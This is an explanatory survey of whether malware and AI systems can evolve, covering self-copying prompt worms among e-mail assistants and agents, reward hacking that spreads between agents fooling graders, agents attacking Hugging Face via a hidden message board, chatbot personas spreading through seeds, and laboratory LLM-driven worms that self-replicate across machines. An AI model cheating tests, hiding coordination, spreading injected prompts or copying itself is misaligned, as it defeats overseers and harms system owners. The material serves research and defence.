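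The closest thing to a new ability came from a virus called Pinfi, which sometimes infected the program files of worms. The worm then carried the virus to other machines, and security products did not always recognise the worm with Pinfi attached. Pinfi's author had written it to infect program files, which include worms, so nobody needed to plan any particular combination. The combination joined two abilities that people had already written, and there is no sign that further changes accumulated.

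No publicly known worm has acquired a new way into machines or a new kind of payload in the wild without a programmer. Iliopoulos and colleagues found only a few attempts to build malware that evolves, all of which failed. *Taking the redpill* (2011) describes an experiment with evolution in x86 code in which natural selection was nearly absent. Abandoned worms are better evidence because they have had years to change. Researchers who tracked Mozi in 2025, for example, saw no new versions. An evolved variant might have escaped notice, but one that spread much better than its ancestor would have been hard to miss.

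### Hendrycks's argument about AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection. There are many of them, they differ, and developers keep and copy features of the ones that do well. This argument does not depend on random errors in machine code. Natural selection usually favours individuals that look after their own interests. Altruism evolves mainly towards relatives, or towards others who can return the favour, and Hendrycks doubts that either would protect humans from much more capable AIs. He concludes that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits, and that humanity could lose control of its future.

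*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates this argument, calls a trait "selfish" if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand would count, even if it didn't intend to gain influence. Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems that choose to seek power because they predict it will be useful, but on Hendrycks's account the systems that gain influence could be the ones that people keep copying.

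Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many obedient, gentle animals because breeders prevented aggressive dogs from reproducing. They think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided what to build, keep and release in the development of GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild, and they could often predict the effect of a change before making it. Boudry and Friederich therefore think AI is closer to a domesticated species than to a wild one.

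They acknowledge that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, the systems would have "gone feral", and selection could make them dangerous.

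### The dispute in 2026 over evolvable AI

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. But they found the comparison with farm animals less reassuring. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that breeders selected for traits such as milk or wool, which do not affect whether people can control the animal. Developers select AI systems for greater cognitive ability, which could help the systems deceive people and escape control.

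Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any person without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess program represents only the game. An AI agent that can write code and use the Internet has many more ways to get out of control.

Boudry also disagrees with Müller and colleagues about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Promising versions join the archive and can become parents. Müller and colleagues think that such techniques are moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people chose the tests that decide which agents reproduce. He is right that this is breeding, but the system also shows that a language model can supply the kind of variation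 that worms lack, since many of its modifications still work.

Müller and colleagues add that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry thinks breeding has usually worked this way, since thousands of medieval farmers chose their own seed without central direction. Some people who modify models may select for harmful abilities, but he attributes that harm to those people and not to blind selection.

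The two sides continued the argument in PNAS in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people can judge increasingly complex systems only by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes much of this but notes that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. He also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because whether it is copied in future does not depend on the deception working.

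Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other machines, and say that this is not yet evolution but could lead to it. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking directly for the ingredients of evolution. Their "evolvability risk assessment" would examine the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities.

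Boudry would also ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. But he doubts that feral AI would end the world, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. Both comparisons have exceptions. Slammer reached nearly every vulnerable machine before anyone could respond, and the amphibian fungus has probably helped wipe out dozens of species.

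The evidence from worms favours Boudry on how close the danger is, but it also shows that feral copying is possible. Conficker and Mozi have kept copying themselves for years without anyone in control, though they hardly vary. AI models vary a great deal, but people still control most of their copying. Selection would become a serious concern if one population varied a great deal and copied itself without human control.

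### What would have to change

To evolve, a worm would first need to vary in ways that often leave it working. Iliopoulos and colleagues suggested that malware could do this by recombining working pieces of code instead of changing random bits. A language model could produce such variation more easily by rewriting a program or a set of instructions. Self-copying prompts, for example, can change as models rewrite them.

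New copies would also have to inherit the changes, and the population would have to last for many generations. Selection has much more opportunity to change a worm that keeps coming back after people remove it than one that infects everything in ten minutes and then stops. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours whatever escapes the control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Years of partial clean-up have not had this effect on Conficker, because its remaining copies are nearly identical. The same clean-up could make a worm whose copies varied more steadily harder to remove.

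Even then, selection would replace only part of what planning does, because it cannot prepare a population for something none of its ancestors faced, except by luck. The intruders in Ukraine sabotaged the relay devices before the operators tried to use them to restore power. Selection could produce a similar step only if earlier copies of a worm had met operators who restored power, and if the copies that happened to damage the relays had left more descendants.

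Selection would also not favor worms for doing damage. Versions of a disk-wiping worm that lost the payload would often spread better, because they would not disable their hosts. Iliopoulos and colleagues think evolution might mostly produce harmless malware. The spread itself could still do harm, as it did with Slammer.

If a language model rewrites a worm at random and only the successful versions survive, the worm adapts by natural selection. But a model can also analyze why the last attack failed and choose a change likely to succeed. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research lists this ability to improve by design as one reason that AI could evolve faster than living things. A worm rewritten this way would adapt at least partly by planning, and it would not need thousands of failed copies to get past each new obstacle.

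## Self-copying prompts and other unplanned spread among AI systems, 2024 to 2026

A self-copying prompt is text that a language model reads and then reproduces in its own output, which reaches other models through e-mail, chat or shared files. The prompt depends on language models much as a virus depends on cells. A virus particle has no metabolism and relies on a cell's machinery to copy its genes and build new particles.

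Like the Slammer worm, a self-copying prompt does not plan. But the language model that receives it can search through files, write a persuasive message and work around errors, whereas Slammer's hosts only ran the code they received. A prompt of a page or less can therefore spread using abilities it does not contain. Only the prompt is copied, unlike in experiments where an AI system copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another machine.

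Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive their user's instructions and the documents they are working on as one stream of text. They cannot always tell the two apart, so a sentence in an incoming e-mail can act as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) were the first to demonstrate a self-copying prompt, in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. They named it Morris II after the 1988 worm and tested it on e-mail assistants that save incoming messages. When the user wants to write something, the assistant looks up the most relevant saved messages and gives them to a language model as background.

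If the assistant retrieved the infected message, the model could copy the prompt into the new e-mail and add private details from the user's other mail, such as phone numbers. The recipient's assistant then saved that e-mail, and the cycle could start again. Because the private details went to the recipient rather than the attacker, the worm was better suited to embarrassing people than to stealing from them.

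The researchers built their own assistant and gave it 20 mailboxes from employees of the energy company Enron, each with 100 messages. They ran 3,000 trials. When the assistant looked up 20 messages at a time, about one in five of its replies and expanded drafts contained both the prompt and private data. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote an e-mail from a subject line alone.

A success rate of one in five is enough for exponential growth. If each user sends 30 such e-mails a day and one recipient in ten has a similar assistant, each infected assistant at first infects 30 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6 others a day, so the number infected doubles every ln 2/0.6 days, or about 28 hours. But this assumes that people send drafts without reading them. The prompt and the private details appeared in the draft, so many users would presumably notice and delete them.

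Cohen and colleagues also passed the prompt through chains of 20 mailboxes, assuming that each assistant retrieved it. Up to the eleventh step, more than 90% of copies were exact and carried private data. By the twentieth, this had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other messages the model had to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the prompt almost perfectly throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%, so a model that follows instructions accurately can spread such a prompt more reliably.

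Their defence, called the Virtual Donkey, compares a model's input with its output and flags output that is too similar. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. It can detect prompts whose wording is not known in advance, because a self-copying prompt has to reproduce itself in the output, though one that still worked after a model had reworded it might go undetected.

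### Worms in networks of AI agents

The assistants in these tests only wrote e-mails. An AI agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can act in many steps, can also run commands, install software and message other agents. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a self-copying prompt could spread among agents on OpenClaw, an open-source platform with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw agents can edit the files that hold their standing instructions, and they reload those files at every start. Once an agent had added the prompt to these files, it carried out the payload after each restart and passed the prompt to agents it met.

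The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, 50 for each combination of five models, three routes of infection and three payloads. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent stored the prompt, carried out the payload and passed the prompt on. The overall success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. The most reliable route was an infected add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, which succeeded in 82% of trials. This is similar to how the Shai-Hulud worms spread through npm packages.

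Add-ons also carried the infection furthest, averaging 4.8 steps in chains of up to five, because every agent downloaded the same file. When agents had to write the prompt out themselves, the average was 3.0 steps. Each rewriting tended to make the instructions vaguer and less authoritative, so later agents were less likely to follow them.

Zhang and colleagues then tested defences on four of the models. Warnings in the agents' instructions helped only partly. The strictest warning, which told agents not to change their own instruction files because of messages, web pages or add-ons, cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Restricting the commands that agents could run stopped every payload, but agents still passed the prompt on in about 70% of trials.

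Only a sandbox stopped the spread completely. It confined the agent's tools to a temporary environment, so any change to the stored instructions disappeared when the session ended. OpenClaw included this option, but none of the 82 GitHub configuration files that could be analyzed enabled it. Many of those files were templates or backups, and only 14 of the files the researchers collected came from active deployments.

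Zhang and colleagues also projected how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents if owners cleaned 5% of the infected ones in each round of messages. Even with the most resistant model, about 95% of agents would end up infected. The projection assumes that every agent contacts five others per round and is as easy to infect as the agents in the laboratory. The researchers acknowledge that the worm would spread more slowly in real channels, because other messages would compete with it and people might notice it.

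In May 2026, Zha and Wang reported in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that prompts had spread through chains of three agents on each of three platforms, and through a chain that crossed between platforms. Nobody had to do anything after the first message. They withheld the platforms' names to give the makers time to fix the problem. They report a 100% success rate for both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't give the number of trials. The result therefore shows that such spread is possible, but not how reliable it is.

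On one platform, agents needed permission to write files to keep the prompt and permission to send messages to spread it, but they could do either without the other. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also prevented the agents from doing their normal work.

Zha and Wang instead propose labelling text from outsiders as untrusted, along with anything an agent writes after reading it. An agent is not allowed to reload untrusted text from its files while it can take risky actions, and it loses the ability to take them after reading a message from outside. They prove that no prompt can keep spreading under these rules, provided that the system never loses track of a label. Fred Cohen's proof does not rule this out, because the defence does not have to decide whether a text is a worm.

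The rules blocked every attack that Zha and Wang tried on one platform, and they report that ordinary tasks still worked. But sending a message to another agent counts as risky, so an agent that had read an outsider's message might need approval before it could reply.

### Ideas that agents pass on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that spread because one agent persuades another. In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and the researchers instructed one of them to promote a cause. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 took up whale conservation and started writing software to translate whale sounds, but they did not take up harmful causes such as AI supremacy. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash took up both kinds of cause.

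In another experiment, ideas passed along chains of agents that kept only their files between meetings. Some ideas kept spreading after losing most of their content. One message began as a claim that AI agents depended on American civilisation and, several steps later, had become a remark about their dependence on Linux computers. Messages that included an instruction to copy them word for word changed much less. Natural selection could act on this variation, although the researchers had already used a language model to improve the messages over many rounds.

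A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents in these chains immune. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to remove the message. Warnings probably worked less well against AgentWorm partly because it could arrive in an add-on, which agents trusted more than a message from a stranger. The two studies also used different models and warnings.

Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the message without having been warned, whereas an unpatched server had no comparable way to block the Slammer worm. When the researchers put the message directly into an agent's standing instructions, the agent deleted it and alerted the other agent it was supposed to infect.

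### Cheating that passes from agent to agent

Behaviour can also spread among agents without anyone writing a prompt to spread it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six main models, recording the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test. They could pass this test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. They were instructed not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete.

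Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

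Copying may not explain all of that gap. Vaid planted one cheater but did not otherwise choose which agents would have cheating neighbours. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, even though they had seen no one cheat. The small-team experiments are stronger evidence of copying because Vaid controlled exactly what each agent saw.

The habit did not last long in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. It lasted longer within a single conversation. There, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

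Warnings from honest agents helped most if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but the number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it had seen an accepted cheat.

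Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but in a Google DeepMind study an agent found one by itself. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematics problems and correctly solved 37 in about an hour. One agent then found a way to fool the program that graded the proofs. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false proofs for the other 34 problems. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24% of the agents objected by auditing the false proofs or warning others, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

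In 2026, during cybersecurity tests, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the tests. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that the agents shared methods on a hidden message board, and that one agent justified continuing partly because of "peers doing it". Anderson thinks the attack spread from agent to agent to some extent. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have mostly encouraged agents that were misbehaving anyway.

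### Chatbot personas that users copy

Some chatbot personas have apparently spread with the help of people. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users, mostly of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, who came to believe in early 2025 that they had "awakened" a conscious being. The personas wrote about similar subjects, such as spirals, recursion and their own survival. Many users then posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out such a persona in someone else's chatbot, or saved "spores", records for recreating a particular persona in another conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half produced such a persona.

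That is reasonable evidence that the texts work and that people share them, but weak evidence about how many personas spread this way, because Lopez read hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and such a sample would over-represent users who wanted to publicise their persona. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says that about 30% of cases led to a project such as spreading seeds, but it describes the same stages in the same terms as Lopez, so it is probably not an independent source.

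The personas could also be similar because they have a common cause, without having spread from one conversation to another. Lopez dates the surge to just after an update to GPT-4o in late March 2025, and thinks that this model could produce such personas without a seed. Papadopoulos and colleagues provide some support for this, since their artificially evolved messages kept acquiring the same themes of resonance, consciousness and persistence, largely regardless of the cause they promoted. Models may associate these themes with ideas that spread, in which case similar personas could appear in conversations that had no contact with each other.

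### Whether the text, the host or the network plans

A self-copying prompt has no model of the world, so it fails Carlsmith's test for planning, but the AI system that reads it may pass. Similarly, the rabies virus has no brain, but it alters the behaviour of dogs, which can find someone to bite. When a target hesitated in the AgentWorm trials, the infected agent wrote follow-up messages suited to the conversation. In *Mind Viruses*, some agents that had adopted AI supremacy wrote programs to copy its manifesto into other files and discussed how to isolate agents that had not joined.

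Older worms could not get around obstacles their authors had not foreseen, which was one of their main weaknesses. The Morris worm's copies, for example, all failed at an unexpected directory. An agent infected by a self-copying prompt might find a way around such an obstacle. But the agent's abilities can also work against the prompt, as they did when Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted it.

Commentators disagree about what the host is when chatbot personas spread. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* treats the persona as the agent and the language model as the material it runs on. *Persona Parasitology*, a later reply, argues that the persona is more like a symptom. On that view, what replicates is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people, and the persona's intentions are a poor guide to how the pattern behaves. A persona could sincerely want to help its user while the pattern spread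 in ways that harmed people.

The reply's account fits the evidence about replication better, since what people copy is the seed or spore. But a pattern can replicate without planning, so Lopez could still be right that the persona does the planning. *Persona Parasitology* predicts that versions spreading by different routes will grow more distinct, and says that if they still looked alike in late 2026, this would count against strong selection. Checking this would take a systematic survey, which neither post attempted.

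Anderson raises the possibility that a group of agents could be the planner. Perhaps contact with the group made each of OpenAI's agents behave worse, or perhaps the group was itself an agent with worse aims than its members. Carlsmith's test for deciding between these is whether describing the group as a planner helps to predict its behaviour.

Treating Vaid's networks as planners with a goal does not help explain their behaviour. What an agent's neighbours did predicts its behaviour fairly well, and a network with cheating as its goal would not have given it up completely on the next problem. OpenAI's agents are a harder case because they eventually set up their message board again, as a planner would, after the company cleared it without noticing what it was. But each agent was looking for the same answers and could work out that a shared board would help, so individual agents' planning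 may be enough to explain this too.

Under either explanation, safety tests of single agents can miss problems, since an agent that almost never cheats alone may cheat readily in a team. Anderson also warns against relying only on evidence that a model has no lasting harmful goals, because many copies could pick up the same harmful aim from a shared message or file and act on it at once.

### Damage outside tests

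The attack on Hugging Face is the most serious known case in which behaviour that spread among AI systems may have contributed to real harm. It began in a test for which OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It is unclear how much of the attack would have happened if the agents had never communicated.

Lopez writes that the effects of chatbot personas have ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. But reading strangers' posts cannot establish what caused a death, or whether the persona came from someone else's seed or from the user's own conversations.

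No self-copying prompt is known to have caused serious damage by spreading on public systems. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveyed 36 attacks that used malicious prompts and classed only three as worms, including AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through shared code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not that one has escaped.

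Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-copying prompts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no sign that any had spread very successfully. When they built their own version of the site, their messages failed there too, because agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages and because other posts diluted the text. They got one to spread moderately well on Gemini 3 Flash only by combining it with conventional malware that overwrote the agent's instructions directly.

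## Worms driven by language models, 2023 to 2026

In an AI-driven worm, a language model chooses how to attack each machine. The worm breaks into ordinary computers, so it has to carry a model or stay in contact with one elsewhere, whereas a self-copying prompt uses models that its victims already run. For several years, researchers tested the necessary abilities one at a time. In 2026, three groups combined most of them in laboratory networks.

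### Tests of the separate abilities, 2023 to 2025

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. The term describes a model that spreads copies of itself without human control and copes with obstacles. METR gave AI agents 12 tasks of the kind such a model would face, and they completed only the easiest. In 2024, METR described the threat of "rogue replication", in which AI agents that nobody controls acquire resources, multiply and evade shutdown. These agents could rent computers with money they had earned or stolen, so they would not have to be worms.

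Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the copying step alone. They counted a replication as successful if a running AI system produced a second one that worked the same way, ran separately and stayed running. In their first study, in December 2024, two open-weight models did this in 50% and 90% of trials. In their second, in March 2025, 11 of 32 systems did so. The systems had to find their own files, copy them, start the copy and fix any errors. This is much less than a worm has to do, because they didn't have to break into anything.

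Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute covered more of the process in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. The tasks tested whether models could obtain resources, steal a model's weights, start copies on new computers and keep them running for long periods. None of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of its components and were improving quickly.

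RepliBench scored each task separately, and a model can do well on individual tasks without being able to complete them all in sequence. A model that succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time will complete all four in only about 41% of attempts.

### Palisade's chain of copies

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes trials with two isolated machines, one running an AI agent and the other a website with a planted flaw. The researchers instructed the agent to break into the second machine and set up a working language model there. A trial succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

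Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 trials (81%). Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36 (6%). That gap is far too large to be chance. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its trials, but then usually failed to copy the very large model files or get the model running. On targets this easy, nearly all of the improvement was in installing software, so the results don't show that the models had become much better at hacking.

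The two Claude models copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than themselves, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, does not release Claude's weights. The success rates exclude trials in which a model refused the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 46 trials and succeeded in 12 of the other 36, so its rate was 33% without the refusals and 15% with them.

The open-weight models did copy themselves, which is more relevant to worms. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 trials using a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU). These models were also improving. Qwen3.5-35B failed all 25 of its trials, while its same-sized successor succeeded in 4 of 31.

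Air and colleagues tested whether copies could make further copies by saving machines that an agent had set up successfully and using them to attack new targets. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of trials at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At the third-step rate, a copy needs about 16 attempts on average to produce one more. If defenders usually removed copies before that many attempts, the outbreak would die out. The targets differed from step to step, so the falling rates may not mean that later copies were less capable.

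Air and colleagues also ran one chain from start to finish without intervening. They gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then spread to a machine in India. Each target had a different flaw. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each.

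If every copy produced another at that pace, their number would double every 54 minutes, which is slower than Code Red. A real outbreak would be slower still, because most attempts fail and because Air and colleagues had told each copy where to find its target. They think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs.

### A worm in a network of 33 machines

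Guan and colleagues released their worm into a network of 33 virtual machines that it had to explore for itself. The machines resembled those a company might have, including servers, office computers and smart devices, and ran many versions of Linux and Windows. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry used, and others were mistakes such as an unchanged default password. The researchers started one copy of the worm, let it run for seven days without intervening, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

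On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator rights on 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and started copies of itself on 20.4 (61.8%). The paper's figure for the share of the network taken over, 73.8%, is wrong because it divides the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 vulnerabilities instead of by the 33 machines.

The worm used an ordinary open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. Earlier evaluations had rated such models too weak for attacks of this kind. Guan and colleagues compensated for the weaknesses with a harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. Their harness divided each attack into stages, reminded the model of what it had already tried and supplied reference material when relevant. It also handled most of the routine work of installing a new copy. Guan and colleagues argue that testing a model without a good harness can seriously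 underestimate what the model can do.

Most individual attacks still failed. The model identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but gained control in only 44%, usually because the code it wrote contained mistakes. Once it had control of a machine, it started a working copy 88% of the time. The worm reached most of the network because other copies tried again where one had failed, and any password one copy found was available to all.

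Three more machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm read published descriptions of the flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can use a flaw within days of its publication would leave much less time for patching than the two months hospitals had before WannaCry.

The worm took about five days to spread from one machine to half the network, or 16.5 machines. That is about four doublings, so the doubling time averaged about 1.2 days, more than 10,000 times as long as Slammer's. But the worm's growth was roughly linear at first, at about three machines a day. Under the growth equation, it would have sped up as its copies multiplied.

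In a larger network, the worm would reach 1,000 machines in about 12 days if it doubled every 1.2 days, but it would need most of a year if it added three machines a day. A network of 33 machines is too small to show which growth pattern is closer to the truth.

Several features of the experiment helped the worm. Every machine was vulnerable, none ran security software, and each could reach all the others. The worm's copies also shared a pool of GPUs provided by the researchers, who did not have enough to give each simulated network its own. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm that starts with only one GPU might spread more slowly.

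The researchers also found that the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, without being instructed to. They had put their containment outside the virtual machines so that the worm could not change it. They checked each infection independently, because a worm that can edit itself can also produce misleading logs.

### Small models on cheap devices

Data-centre GPUs are scarcer than the household devices that Mirai infected. Zhou and Freeman (2026), both at Anthropic, tested whether small models could spread among cheap devices instead. They published their results on 12 October in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

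In one test, a model with 26 billion parameters ran on 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held a piece. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the model produced 0.39 tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes.

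Guan and colleagues' worm made hundreds of requests to its model for each target. If an attack took 300 requests with 500-token answers, the 15 boxes would need about four and a half days to complete it. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect the number of infected devices to take days to double.

In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. A worm with fixed rules could do this only on hardware its author had prepared for.

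The test closest to an actual worm used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. But it was too large to run on those machines, so it directed the process from a separate server. The machines also had an open connection that required no login. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper limit on how well such a worm would do in reality. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

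Small models did better when they could leave notes for later copies, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to up to 84% in later ones. The notes let a population improve without changing the model or waiting for less successful copies to die out, so this kind of adaptation can be much faster than natural selection.

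Zhou and Freeman forecast that a small model would match GLM-5.2 in these tests by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their past rate. They called this a rough estimate. In early December it was still too soon to call the forecast wrong. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would have done so in a simplified test, and Zhou and Freeman write only that small self-replicating models "may be possible soon after".

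A single cheap device can hold only a very small model. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, the blogger Adrian Saxton (2026) reports testing a model with a billion parameters on that computer, which has 4 GB of memory, the same as each television box. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's trial is weak evidence, but it illustrates the choice a worm's author would face on such hardware, between a model that makes elementary mistakes and one that takes days to finish an attack.

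### How fixed and AI-driven worms compare

In the growth equation, a worm's speed depends on r, the number of machines each copy can probe per second, and N, the number of vulnerable machines. An AI-driven worm has a much lower r than Slammer but potentially a much larger N. Slammer could infect only computers with one flaw in one product, while Guan and colleagues' worm could attack Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices through any known weakness that its model could find and exploit.

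One patch therefore achieves much less than it did against WannaCry. Patching one flaw on a machine in the 33-machine network would have closed one route, but the worm might still have got in through another flaw or with a password from a neighbouring machine. Ordinary maintenance can still work, because the worm used only published flaws and common mistakes, but defenders have to fix nearly all of them. Guan and colleagues also recommend restricting which machines can connect to each other, which slows a worm whatever flaw it uses.

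Defenders would have more time than they had against Slammer. Simulations by Moore and colleagues suggest that defenders can contain a worm if they cut off infected machines faster than each one infects another. For a worm that doubles every 1.2 days, that means cutting off each machine within about 1.8 days, compared with 20 minutes for a worm like Code Red. People can work that fast, but they first have to notice the worm. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for an organisation to detect an intrusion, and the worm in the 33-machine network had reached half its targets in five days. Faster GPUs and more efficient models would shorten the time available.

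AI-driven worms need far more computing power than earlier worms. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times as much as Slammer. Only 5 of the 33 machines in Guan and colleagues' network counted as having GPUs. Copies on the other machines sent their requests to a model running elsewhere, so the worm could use even small devices. Defenders who found every machine running the model could leave all the other copies unable to plan an attack. Finding only some of them would not be enough, because the copies switch to whichever GPUs remain. Since the model is open-weight, no company can cut off the worm's access to it.

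It is least clear how easy such a worm would be to detect. Unlike Slammer, which flooded networks with identical packets, an AI-driven worm makes fewer attempts and writes new code for each target. In the Palisade trials, agents transferred the model files in several ways, and some downloaded them from a public website although nobody had suggested it. Such large transfers and heavy GPU use would look suspicious in a hospital but normal at a company that works with AI. Guan and colleagues' worm left recognisable traces, but they had deliberately not designed it to hide, and neither study included defenders trying to catch the worms.

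### Planning without strategic awareness

Guan and colleagues' worm passes Carlsmith's test for agentic planning, which Slammer and the Morris worm failed. For each machine, the language model proposes a plan based on what it has observed so far. In a second request, the model compares this plan with a record of earlier attempts and removes anything that has already failed. After the worm acts, the model summarises the result, and the cycle repeats. Unlike with the Morris worm, someone who knew only that this worm's goal was to spread could predict that it would look for another way in after a failure.

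The model did not do all of this by itself. It tended to keep trying approaches that could not work, so the researchers programmed the harness to move it on after repeated failures. They also fixed the order of the stages in advance. But Carlsmith asks whether it is useful to treat a whole system as a planner, and the system here includes the harness.

None of the 2026 worms showed any sign of strategic awareness. Their plans covered how to get into the next machine and start a copy there, but not what control of a network would make possible or how its owners might respond. Guan and colleagues' worm gained computing power as it captured GPUs, but this was not a sign of seeking power, because its designers had built the behavior into the harness, much as Morris had built disguises into his worm.

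This is fairly weak evidence about what the models can do, because the researchers gave them a narrow task and little reason to think beyond it. Guan and colleagues' worm also had no instructions or tools for hiding, so its failure to hide is little indication of what the model understood. If asked, a modern language model can explain what a program could do with more computing power or why people might want to shut it down. Strategic awareness also requires using that knowledge to make plans, and these experiments did not test whether the models would.

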